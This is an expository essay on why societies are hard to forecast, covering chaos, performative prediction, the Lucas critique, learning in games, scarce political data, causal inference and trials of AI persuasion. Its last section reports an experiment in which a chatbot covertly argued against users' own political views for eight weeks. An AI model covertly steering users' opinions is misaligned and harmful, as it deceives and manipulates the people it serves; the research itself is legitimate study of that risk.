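Weather forecasters do something similar. Most weather models now add some randomness to the formulas that represent processes too small for the models, such as the formation of individual clouds. These formulas used to be fixed, which Palmer argues contributes to systematic errors. Lorenz had warned that such formulas, like learned models, may fail outside the range of the data behind them. All standard weather measurements come from a warm period between ice ages, so a formula based on them might not hold in an ice age.

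### Evidence for chaos in societies

Irregular data don't establish that a society is chaotic, since random shocks also produce them. With weather, researchers can run a trusted set of equations twice from nearly the same state to see whether the runs diverge. No such equations exist for societies, and researchers can't rerun history. AI Impacts notes that even in recordings of brain activity, which researchers can repeat, chaos is hard to distinguish from noise outside a few unusual conditions such as epileptic seizures.

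The shape of the error curve would be better evidence. If independent shocks of one point per quarter add up, the typical error is two points after one year and four points after four years. An initial error of one point that doubles every year also reaches two points after one year, but 16 after four. To distinguish these patterns, researchers need forecasts that start out very accurate, because otherwise the error levels off before its shape becomes clear. They would also have to check that any exponential growth came from the society and not from the model.

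Researchers could instead look for two moments in history that were almost the same and measure how fast events diverged, but such close matches are extremely rare. If ten independent quantities each have a one-in-ten chance of matching, only about one pair of moments in ten billion will match on all of them. A similar calculation once suggested that forecasting weather from data alone would take about $10^{30}$ years of records. AI models learned to do it from about 40 years, partly because neural networks don't need near-identical precedents, as Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain. The shortage of close matches therefore makes it hard to prove that a society is chaotic, but it is weak evidence that nobody can learn to predict one.

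Elections decided by a few votes come closer to an experiment. Researchers could compare countries where a party just won with countries where it just lost. If the average gap between the two groups kept widening for decades, that would be strong evidence that small differences can have lasting effects. If the gap closed, chaos would still be possible, because chaotic differences can go in any direction and cancel out in an average.

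A planner can judge predictability separately for different outcomes in a society. Totals of many separate decisions, such as the number of births or the demand for electricity, tend to be more predictable than the decisions themselves because individual variations partly average out. This averaging helps little in predicting a coup, a leader's choice to go to war or the result of a close vote, which depend on a few people or a narrow margin.

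Averaging also fails when many people respond to the same event. If each of $n$ governments ratifies with probability $p$, and any two decisions have a correlation of $c$, the variance of the share that ratifies is

$$p(1-p)\left[\frac{1-c}{n} + c\right].$$

Adding more governments shrinks only the first term. Suppose each of the coalition's 100 governments has a 75% chance of ratifying. If they decide independently, the chance of reaching 60 ratifications is above 99.9%. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because they all face the same energy prices, that chance falls to roughly 85%. It would be about the same with 10,000 governments and a target of 6,000.

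## People who respond to predictions and plans

Governments react to forecasts as well as to energy prices. A published forecast that a treaty will succeed may prompt its opponents to campaign, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that such reactions make economic forecasting impossible with theory and statistics alone, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023). The survey also points out that reactions can undermine a prediction or help fulfil it. If an app predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and congest it. If a website predicts that people will like a video and displays it prominently, more people watch it.

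### Forecasts that survive publication

Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in the same year, gave the first formal replies to Morgenstern. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which don't affect the outcome, from public ones, which people can react to. Let $R(p)$ be the outcome after someone publishes the forecast $p$. The public forecast is correct if $R(p) = p$. Such a forecast always exists if $p$ and $R(p)$ both lie between 0 and 1 and $R$ is continuous (has no sudden jumps). The graph of $R$ is then an unbroken line from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

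Suppose the treaty has an 80% chance of success if its opponents think it is doomed and stay at home. The higher the published forecast, the more of them campaign, so that the true probability becomes

$$R(p) = 0.8 - 0.5p.$$

If a forecaster privately works out the 80% figure and then publishes it, the chance falls to 40%. Publishing 40% raises it to 60%. The published forecast matches the resulting chance only at $0.8/1.5$, or about 53.3%.

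To find the self-consistent forecast, the forecaster has to know how people will react, including how many will believe the forecast. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) calls this requirement stringent. If half the opponents ignore forecasts, so that 0.5 becomes 0.25 in the formula, publishing 53.3% leads to a true chance of 66.7%, and the self-consistent forecast is 64%. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) also finds, in a model of markets under uncertainty, that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

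Palacio-Vera divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. A government that ratifies a treaty because everyone else seems to be doing so is a tracker. One that ratifies only if the treaty is in danger, and otherwise leaves the burden to others, is a hermit. If all governments are trackers and believe the forecast, either a forecast of success or a forecast of failure can come true, so the forecaster has some power to choose the result. Palacio-Vera finds that with enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. This result assumes that people revise their expectations after each mistake.

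Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy may not produce the self-consistent forecast either. The Brier score normally gives forecasters a reason to state their true beliefs. But suppose the treaty benefits from a bandwagon effect, with $R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p$. The self-consistent forecast is 60%, with an expected score of 0.24. Publishing 100% raises the true chance to 80% and earns a better expected score of 0.20, even though the forecast is 20 points too high. A reader's comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that the forecaster gains both by being accurate and by making the outcome easier to predict.

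### Retraining a model on a world that reacts

A forecast can affect the outcome it predicts even if nobody publishes it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the borrower a high interest rate, and so makes default more likely. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts.

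Perdomo and colleagues write $\theta$ for the model's adjustable numbers and $D(\theta)$ for the data that the world produces once people act on that model. A model is performatively stable if no other model fits its own data better. The obvious way to find one is to use a model, collect the new data, refit the model and repeat. They proved that this converges on a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

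Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. The loss function measures how badly a model fits, and $\gamma$ is its minimum curvature around its best point. The constant $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$.

In the first treaty example, with squared error as the loss, $\gamma$ equals $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. Retraining therefore halves the error each time, and the forecasts go from 80% to 40%, 60%, 50% and 55%, approaching 53.3%. If the opponents reacted more strongly, so that $R(p) = 1 - p$, the forecasts would alternate between 80% and 20% forever. A forecast of 50% would still be correct after the opponents reacted to it, but retraining would never reach it.

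Forecasting is harder when people react suddenly. If opponents force a referendum that is certain to kill the treaty whenever its published chance of success is 50% or more, and the treaty is certain to succeed otherwise, no single forecast is correct. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can still do well on average by randomizing, for example by publishing 49.9% half the time and 50.1% the rest. It also proves that algorithms can efficiently learn forecasts whose probabilities match how often events happen, even when reactions are sudden, as long as the reactions affect only outcomes and not the facts the forecaster starts from. However, the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, and there are few treaties to learn from.

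Forecasts of this kind can also be useless. If people make every forecast come true, so that $R(p) = p$, a forecaster who always publishes 50% will be right on average. But those forecasts never help anyone tell success from failure, while a forecast of 100% would have been right every time.

Both retraining and Perdomo's algorithms require that the same forecasts always produce the same reaction, but politicians remember what happened last time and may react differently. Each round of retraining also needs new data, which a coalition working on one ten-year treaty would rarely get. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) found in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that reusing data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge in more cases, and faster in their tests, but this still requires data from earlier rounds.

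A stable model can be a bad guide to action. If the coalition's model predicts that certain governments will never ratify, the coalition makes them no offers, they don't ratify, and the data seem to prove the model right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. They say predictions can become accurate in two ways, by learning how the world is or by steering it towards outcomes that are easier to predict. A political planner wants to steer the world towards a better result for itself rather than a more predictable one. It therefore needs people to respond to its plans, and the difficulty is predicting how they will react.

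### The Lucas critique

Most models of society are fitted to what happened under past policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that a new policy can change the relationships such a model relies on. In the models he criticized, a planner tries out different policies on an economy that follows fixed equations, but those equations summarize people's decisions, which depend on what policy people expect.

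Lucas's best-known example is the link between inflation and output. Sellers who see their own price rise can't tell at first whether demand for their product has grown or all prices are going up, so they produce more. Suppose each point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5%, and people have come to expect 2% inflation. The data will then show a reliable pattern:

$$\text{extra output} = 0.5 \times (\text{inflation} - 2).$$

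Inflation of 6% would raise output by 2% only until people came to expect it. The 2 in the equation would then become a 6 and the gain would disappear, so a planner who used the equation to predict a permanent gain would be wrong. The 0.5 can change too, because sellers who live with erratic inflation learn to pay less attention to a rise in their own price.

Expectations can also make a policy stronger than past data suggest. Lucas roughly estimated that an investment tax credit that typically lasts one year and then disappears for five has about 4.5 times the effect of one that firms expect to be permanent, because firms hurry to invest before it ends. The treaty coalition's policies could also turn out stronger or weaker than past data suggest. A single unexpected loan might win over a hesitant government, but if the coalition has a standing policy of lending to hesitant governments, they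 all have a reason to hesitate.

The Lucas critique mostly does not apply to short-term forecasting. Forecasters in the 1970s did well by continually adjusting their models to recent errors, and Lucas expected them to improve further. But he argued that this success was no evidence that the same models could compare policies.

Lucas thought that economists could predict responses to a policy if it followed a stable rule that everyone understood, because they could then study how behaviour had varied with such rules in the past. He thought no conceivable model could predict responses to arbitrary, unannounced policies. That seems too strong as a general claim, since people can't adjust to a change they haven't noticed, and many habits change slowly. Lucas replied that some policies alter behaviour at once, and that the slow changes still count as costs. Some econometricians argue that Lucas's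 critique seldom explains why real models break down. How much a relationship shifts is an empirical question, and answering it for the coalition's loans would require data on earlier policy changes, which are scarce.

### Opponents who learn

Rivals may want to make a planner's predictions fail, unlike citizens who respond to a tax credit. Foster and Young (2001) prove in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that in some games, two perfectly rational opponents can't learn to predict each other.

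The paper's example is matching pennies. Every day Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Alice wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. The prizes are small treats, such as an ice cream or a bag of chips, and neither player knows how much the other likes each treat. If Alice is sure that Bob will play tails, she will play tails too. But if Bob foresees this, he will play heads, and her prediction will be wrong.

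Both players can predict well only if at least one of them intends to choose at random and the other knows the odds. A perfectly rational player chooses at random only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same to them. Since their tastes could fall anywhere in a continuous range, the probability of an exact tie is zero. At least one player must therefore be getting the opponent's odds wrong, which is a worse failure of prediction than not knowing how a fair coin will land.

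The proof covers players who plan ahead, whatever method they use to learn from each other's actions. It applies to two-player games where one side's gain is almost exactly the other's loss and where, in every equilibrium, both players choose at random among all their moves. In such games, at least one player almost certainly never learns to predict the other. According to the published abstract, prediction fails "a positive fraction of the time", so it need not fail in every round.

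This argument depends heavily on perfect rationality. If players tossed a coin whenever two options were nearly equally good, they wouldn't need an exact tie, and both could predict the odds fairly well. Foster and Young also discuss an earlier theorem by Kalai and Lehrer, in which rational players do learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give at least some probability to the strategy the opponent is actually using. That condition can be hard to meet. Someone who assumes that the opponent is tossing a biased coin gives no probability to the true strategy, which is to pick heads for certain on some days and tails on others.

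Even where the theorem holds, an outside observer may see regular behaviour. For example, the long-run share of heads can stabilise though neither player can predict the next day's choice. The coalition can use such regularities to forecast a dispute between two other governments, but in its own campaign it is a player rather than an outside observer.

A player who can't predict an opponent won't necessarily lose. In matching pennies with equal stakes, a player who chooses each move by tossing a fair coin breaks even on average against any opponent, even one with a better world model.

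### Chaotic learning

Foster and Young's players are perfectly rational. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied players who learn from experience, using a rule that experimental economists have found to be a reasonable approximation of how people learn. Each of two players keeps a score $Q_i$ for every move $i$ and updates it after each round:

$$Q_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i + \text{(average payoff of move } i \text{ against the opponent's current strategy)}.$$

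Players are more likely to choose moves with higher scores. The number $\alpha$ sets how fast players forget, and at $\alpha = 0$ they remember everything. Galla and Farmer gave each player 50 moves, drew the payoffs at random and then kept them fixed.

Players' strategies tended to settle down when they forgot quickly and one side's gain was the other's loss. When players had long memories and their payoffs were less strongly opposed, their strategies often cycled or became chaotic. Some moves almost disappeared for long periods and then suddenly became popular. Galla and Farmer note that experiments suggest people's memories are in or near the range that produces chaos, although most of those experiments used games with few moves.

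Such players are harder to predict when the chaos has a higher dimension, which is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe the motion. A careful observer can predict what comes next in low-dimensional chaos from similar moments in the past, but in high-dimensional chaos such matches are too rare. Galla and Farmer conjecture that no method of learning from past data could then do better than treating the behaviour as random. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found that chaos can occur even with two players and two moves each, but the chaos in those games is low-dimensional.

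Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to larger groups. As the number of players grows, the range of conditions in which they all converge on a single equilibrium shrinks, and it appears to vanish as the number grows without limit. Players with long memories and opposed interests usually behave chaotically, while those with shared interests settle into one of many stable patterns. Large games have too many payoffs to simulate ($10^{11}$ for ten players with ten moves each), so the result for large groups comes from an approximate calculation that agreed reasonably well with simulations of smaller games.

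These games leave out much of what makes politics regular, so the treaty may not belong in the chaotic range, even with 100 governments. The games have random payoffs, and their players never confer. Real governments negotiate, and outsiders can partly predict their interests from facts such as which countries export coal. All the governments also gain something from a stable climate, which brings the treaty closer to the case with many stable patterns. The coalition would then have to predict which pattern the governments will settle into, and an early push might determine the outcome.

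Institutions also limit the number of possible moves. A parliament, for example, votes yes or no on a known date. Public commitments can go further by making one move best whatever others do. If leaving the treaty would never gain a government more than three units, and breaking its public promise to stay would lose it five, the coalition can predict that the government will stay without knowing its rivals' plans. In Foster and Young's extension to larger groups, all but two players have one move that is always best, so anyone can predict what those players will do.

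Many politicians also want to be predictable. An ally gains by being reliable, and a threat works only if the other side believes it. Matching pennies is a better model of a surprise election or a contest over which swing districts to campaign in. The impossibility results therefore apply mainly to the openly hostile parts of a campaign, and to the timing and targets of moves more than their general direction.

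If many governments started using world models, politics could become less predictable. *Collective motion of predictive swarms* simulates agents that compete for a resource and try to predict each other. Even a small ability to predict made the system unlikely to settle down. A few predictive agents did better than a crowd of simpler ones, but when many agents could predict, those with more foresight got less of the resource. The simulated agents were very simple, so this is only suggestive. Still, a model trained on diplomacy from before rival governments had such tools might misjudge how those governments act once they have them.

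### Private forecasts and visible actions

Forecasts that the coalition keeps to itself, which Grunberg and Modigliani would call private, change nothing until the coalition acts on them. The bank's borrowers never see its predictions, only the interest rate. Foster and Young's players don't publish their predictions either, but the predictions still fail because each player can watch what the other does.

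A hypothetical example shows how quickly actions can reveal a private forecast. Suppose the coalition has used a secret model to identify the 10 decisive governments out of 100. Each year it courts 80% of the decisive governments and 20% of the others, choosing afresh each time. A rival that knows these rates but not the names starts with a 10% probability that any given government is decisive. The rival can raise that probability to 31% after seeing the coalition court the government once, and to 88% after seeing it do so three years in a row.

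To reveal nothing about its forecast, the coalition would have to approach both groups at the same rate. With the same 26 approaches a year, it would reach between two and three decisive governments instead of eight. It could conceal the forecast only partly, but any concealment of a good forecast means making less use of it.

Secrecy works best for a single move that takes effect before anyone can respond, such as an offer made the night before a vote. A ten-year strategy gives rivals 40 quarters of actions to study. Lucas argued that secrecy also makes people's reactions harder to predict, because they don't know what rule the government is following. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". A coalition that announces its loan policy is easier to exploit, but the other governments' responses become more predictable.

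A planner can look for the action that does best after rivals respond, instead of hiding its forecasts. Programs that play the board game Diplomacy try to do this. Perdomo and colleagues point out that the best model in a world that reacts to it is also the best first move in a game where the other side sees that move before replying. The planner's forecasts don't need to stay secret if the plan still works after rivals guess them, but the planner does need a fairly accurate model of how rivals will respond.

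## What available data can teach a model of society

To predict how rivals will respond, a model has to learn from records of how governments and citizens have behaved. These records are enormous, but most describe ordinary days.

Text makes up the largest part of the available data. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, has saved more than 300 billion pages since 2008, and many language models have trained on selections from it. Over 40% of its pages are in English and most are recent, so the debates of a small country's parliament in the 1970s may be missing. Event databases turn news reports into rows of who did what to whom. The largest, GDELT, does this automatically and holds hundreds of millions of records going back to 1979, but it counts some events several times and misses those that no newspaper covered. At ACLED, which tracks political violence and protest, researchers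 code the reports themselves. Its records start in 1997 and for years covered only Africa.

Numerical data are scarcer. The World Bank's main collection has about 1,500 indicators for 217 economies, many of them annual series that start in 1960 and have long gaps for poor countries. Quarterly figures for US output go back to 1947 and cover about 320 quarters, but only 12 recessions. The World Values Survey has collected data on people's beliefs in more than 100 countries since 1981, but only about once every five years, or once every 20 steps of the treaty coalition's quarterly model. Some researchers fill gaps like this by having language models answer survey questions in place of people. Technology companies have much more frequent data on what people read, buy and write, but outsiders can see less of it than they used to. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed its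 research tool CrowdTangle in 2024.

V-Dem is the standard source for the histories of whole countries. It contains ratings of political institutions in about 200 countries, with some going back to 1789. Thousands of experts supply the ratings, often decades after the events. An expert who knows that a democracy collapsed in 1973 may rate its courts in 1972 more harshly, and a model trained on such ratings will seem better at prediction than it is.

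### Few wars, many treaties

About 200 states over 75 years would give at most 15,000 country-years, and the true number is smaller because the United Nations had 60 members in 1950 and has 193 now. There are far fewer examples of the events that matter most to a strategist. The Correlates of War project lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007 with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and only 38 of them began after 1945. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts from 1950 to 2010, about half of them successful. Changes of world order, like those of 1815, 1945 and 1991, have happened only a handful of times in two centuries.

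If an event has not happened during the period on record, the record puts only a loose upper limit on its probability. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945. If the chance were the same every year and the years were independent, that record would be compatible with any annual chance up to 3.6%, at the usual 95% level. Over ten years, the chance could be anywhere from almost zero to 31%. A model that gives a narrower range must rely on evidence or assumptions beyond the number of years without nuclear use.

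Cases are also connected. Six communist governments in Eastern Europe lost power within a few months of 1989. They fill six rows in a database, but they are close to being a single event, since each collapse encouraged the next and all of them followed a change of policy in Moscow. If $n$ cases have a correlation of $c$ with each other, they contain as much information about the average rate as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)c}$$

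independent cases. With a correlation of 0.1, the decisions of 100 governments on one treaty are worth about nine independent decisions.

The coalition still has more data to learn from than someone who wants to predict world wars. One database lists more than 1,300 multilateral environmental agreements, protocols and amendments, and dozens of governments had to decide on many of them. A model could learn a fair amount from these about which kinds of parliament ratify quickly, but much less about what happens when a great power leaves a climate treaty, because that has hardly ever happened.

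### The Fragile Families Challenge

More detail about each case makes up for a shortage of cases less well than one might hope. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known evidence, a contest that used data from a long-running study of families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the parents, teachers and children, visited the families' homes and tested the children's development.

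The 160 teams received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. For half of the families they also received six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether it had faced eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken job training. The teams had to predict these outcomes for other families. Salganik and colleagues scored them with

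$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the outcome for family $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ is the average outcome among the families in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0.

The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than the baseline's. A simple model did nearly as well with four variables, three describing the mother when the child was born and one measuring the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. The teams used many methods, yet their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, so a better algorithm of the same general kind would probably not have helped much.

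The task was also easier than real forecasting. The teams could see how other families had fared when their children were 15, so they could allow for anything that had affected everyone in the meantime, such as a recession. The treaty coalition has no outcomes from the next ten years to learn from, so it cannot make the same adjustment.

The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median $R^2$ was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. Some outcomes were much more predictable, with an $R^2$ of 0.63 for whether the child's parents were married to each other and 0.53 for household income. Outcomes about parents had a median of 0.11, against 0.02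 for outcomes about the teenagers, and scales that combined several questions were more predictable than single questions. Quantities that change slowly and averages may also be easier to predict in politics. But Cantrell and colleagues had data on only 2,121 families and left newer methods, such as models pretrained on many different tables of data, for later research.

High accuracy scores can also mislead. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, discusses forecasts of scientists' h-index, a measure of how much others cite their work. The forecasts look accurate mainly because the index accumulates, which the review calls "illusory predictability". A count of ratifications accumulates in the same way. If 45 governments have ratified a treaty, a model given that total will be nearly right about next year's, even if it cannot predict which government will ratify next.

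### Why rich data predicted lives poorly

To find out what the predictions had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse at school than the winning model predicted. They split the expected squared error into two parts:

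$$\text{prediction error} = \text{irreducible error} + \text{learning error}.$$

Irreducible error arises when people who look identical in the data have different outcomes. Learning error is the gap between a model's prediction for these people and their true average outcome.

Some prediction errors came from events that happened after the last survey the models could use. A boy given the pseudonym Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother found out. Another child, Bella, began to struggle after her father died. In other cases the information existed earlier but nobody had recorded it. Lola, for example, did better than predicted, with help from an elderly neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt who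 gave her mother a job.

So "irreducible" here means that the error can't be reduced with the data supplied. Someone who checked on Charles every month would have seen the problem. Similarly, a coalition that reviews events each quarter will learn of an election result that no ten-year forecast could include.

More data is therefore not a simple remedy. Adding cases reduces learning error but leaves irreducible error unchanged. Irreducible error falls when variables are added, but learning can become harder because the number of possible combinations grows rapidly. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a model would have 500,500 quantities to estimate from about 2,000 families. Political data similarly include thousands of facts about each country but cover few countries.

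Totals are easier to predict than individual lives, so the Challenge is weak evidence against forecasting public opinion or energy demand. It is more relevant to plans that depend on a few people, such as a prime minister whose coalition partner falls ill before a vote.

### Intentions that nobody recorded

A Dutch contest allows a direct comparison between a huge dataset and a small one that contains the right question. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some models used government registers of about 6 million people, covering their income, homes, families and social networks. Others used a survey of 1,382 people, which included questions about whether and when they intended to have children.

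The best register model identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the births it predicted happened. For the best survey model, the figures were 66% and 91%. Births were more common in the survey sample, which made the task easier, but when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people, the register model still had the larger error. More training cases would not have closed the gap, since the register model hardly improved beyond about 100,000. A model that used only people's stated intentions came fairly close to the best survey model.

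Sivak and colleagues also simulated the role of luck in conception and pregnancy. They estimated that the highest achievable F1 score, which combines the two percentages and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey data. The best survey model scored 0.76, so there was room for improvement.

The treaty depends on leaders' intentions as births depend on parents' intentions, but a survey is much less likely to reveal what leaders intend. A minister who already plans to ratify has good reason to look undecided while the coalition is offering loans. Even governments with large intelligence services miss decisive facts. When American officials considered invading Cuba in October 1962, they didn't know that the Soviet forces there already had tactical nuclear warheads. The public learned about the warheads only in 1992.

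Government archives help a little, because many governments open their files after 20 or 30 years. A model could learn from them how leaders' public statements used to differ from what they said in private, but it would then be applying the habits of one generation of politicians to the next. The coalition can also infer intentions from costly actions. A government that has already started to close its coal plants is probably serious about the treaty, whatever its ministers say.

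### Seeing and doing

Even with a perfect record of every loan offer and every vote, the coalition might be unable to work out what its own offers would achieve. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) sorts questions into the three layers of a hierarchy named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl: seeing (how often do governments with loans ratify?), doing (how many would ratify if we gave them loans?) and imagining (would this government have ratified without its loan?).

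One of their examples, originally about a medical treatment, works just as well for loans. Suppose that governments fall into four equally large groups:

| Received a loan? | Ratified? | Would ratify with a loan, if loans have no effect | Would ratify with a loan, if loans sway the last group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No | Yes |

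An observer can see only the first two columns. Half of the governments with loans ratified, and so did half of those without. Lending to every government would leave ratification at 50% in the world described by the third column, but raise it to 75% in the world described by the fourth. Both worlds produce identical records, so the coalition can't tell which one it is in, however many of these records it collects.

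Bareinboim and colleagues describe a system by equations that determine each variable from other variables and chance. They prove that for every such system, there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some action. Experiments also almost never settle all questions about what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently.

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem still allows causal conclusions from observation, but only with some knowledge of how the system works. Their second example shows how much difference a little of that knowledge can make. In an imaginary population, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and kills the rest. Doctors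 give it mostly to patients with high blood pressure, which in this population only resistant people have.

Now suppose a researcher knows that the doctors used blood pressure to decide who got the drug, and has each patient's blood pressure on record. Among patients with high blood pressure, 100% survive with the drug and 70% without it. Among the others, the figures are 1.6% and 31%. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the population, 24% and 76%, gives overall survival rates of 25% with the drug and 40% without it. These rates are correct, so the researcher has recovered the effect of an action without an experiment.

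The coalition could do the same with loans if it knew why past lenders chose the governments they did. Often they relied on private judgements about who was wavering, which no database records. Hidden facts therefore make forecasts worse and also remove the information needed to tell cause from coincidence.

### Lotteries, trials and borrowed knowledge

In a natural experiment, something close to a lottery decides who receives a policy, so researchers can estimate its effect without knowing why some people received it. For example, India reserved the leadership of a third of its village councils for women and in some states chose the villages at random. The economists Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo compared 265 councils and found that women leaders invested more in what women in their villages had asked for, such as drinking water. Because the villages were chosen at random, other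 differences between them do not explain this result on average.

Results like this are reliable for the place and policy that produced them. A world model has to apply them elsewhere, where people may respond differently, and the relationships they measure can change when policy changes. Lotteries are also more common for village councils and school places than for alliances, and a global climate treaty can't be randomly assigned because it would cover the whole planet and leave no comparison group.

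General text may help to connect such scattered results. Lundberg and colleagues argue that when there are many variables, learning requires either a vast number of cases or a great deal of expert knowledge from outside the data. They saw no sign that experts know enough about the course of people's lives. A language model adds broader outside knowledge, because its training text describes thousands of negotiations, the results of trials and historians' arguments about causes. A model trained on such text learns from other people's interventions as well as from passive observation, so the theorem doesn't limit it to correlation. But it also inherits the mistakes in that text, and historians still disagree about what caused the First World War.

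In the Dutch contest, a language model fine-tuned on life histories written as text had an F1 score of 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of a conventional method. This result comes from one model on one task, and the histories probably lacked most of what decided the outcome. Knowledge from a language model's earlier training can reduce learning error, but it can't supply unrecorded facts about a particular couple or cabinet.

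### Persuasion in trials and in ordinary use

Persuasion is one of the few political actions that researchers can randomize on a large scale, so it is a good test of how well trial results generalize. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, people rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

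Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and stood to win cash prizes, moved people by 8.3 points. The AI moved them by 4.6 points more, and it beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 study bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, it tied with coached debaters, so its advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce.

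When the researchers contacted participants again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Two measurements can't show whether the effect will keep fading. If the AI's effect halves every 3.6 months, which fits both figures, it will fall to about 0.1 points after two years. If instead most of it fades quickly and the rest is permanent, the 1.9 points will still be there in year ten. A campaign could build on a lasting effect by reaching new people each year, but if the effect kept fading, it would have to keep persuading the same people.

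In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday life. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's own view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject at the end.

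The single conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, while the eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted them by 0.034. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these shifts would equal about 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point, respectively. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7.

The two treatments differed in much more than how long they lasted. Everyone assigned to the open conversation got it, whereas 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject, even after Velez and colleagues added prompts about the economy to the home page. The covert messages were also shorter, with a median of 54 words naming basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, when it was at its strongest.

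Some of their other figures help separate these causes. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. A planner who knew this, and assumed that each of them would respond as strongly as in the open conversation, would predict an overall shift of about 0.18 standard deviations, still five times too large. Velez and colleagues estimate the effect on those who heard the argument at 0.068 standard deviations. Among people who had an opening for such a conversation within a day of the final survey, the estimate is 0.14, so fading probably explains part of the shortfall. This comparison is less secure because those people were not randomly selected.

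Scaling the eight-week effect up to ten years would have been even more inaccurate. The weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect built up, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many opportunities to persuade them were no more persuaded. Adding up the effect over the 65 eight-week periods in ten years would nevertheless predict that the covert campaign shifts opinion by more than two standard deviations, enough to turn most opponents into supporters. Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, and over several years that reaction could matter more than the persuasion.

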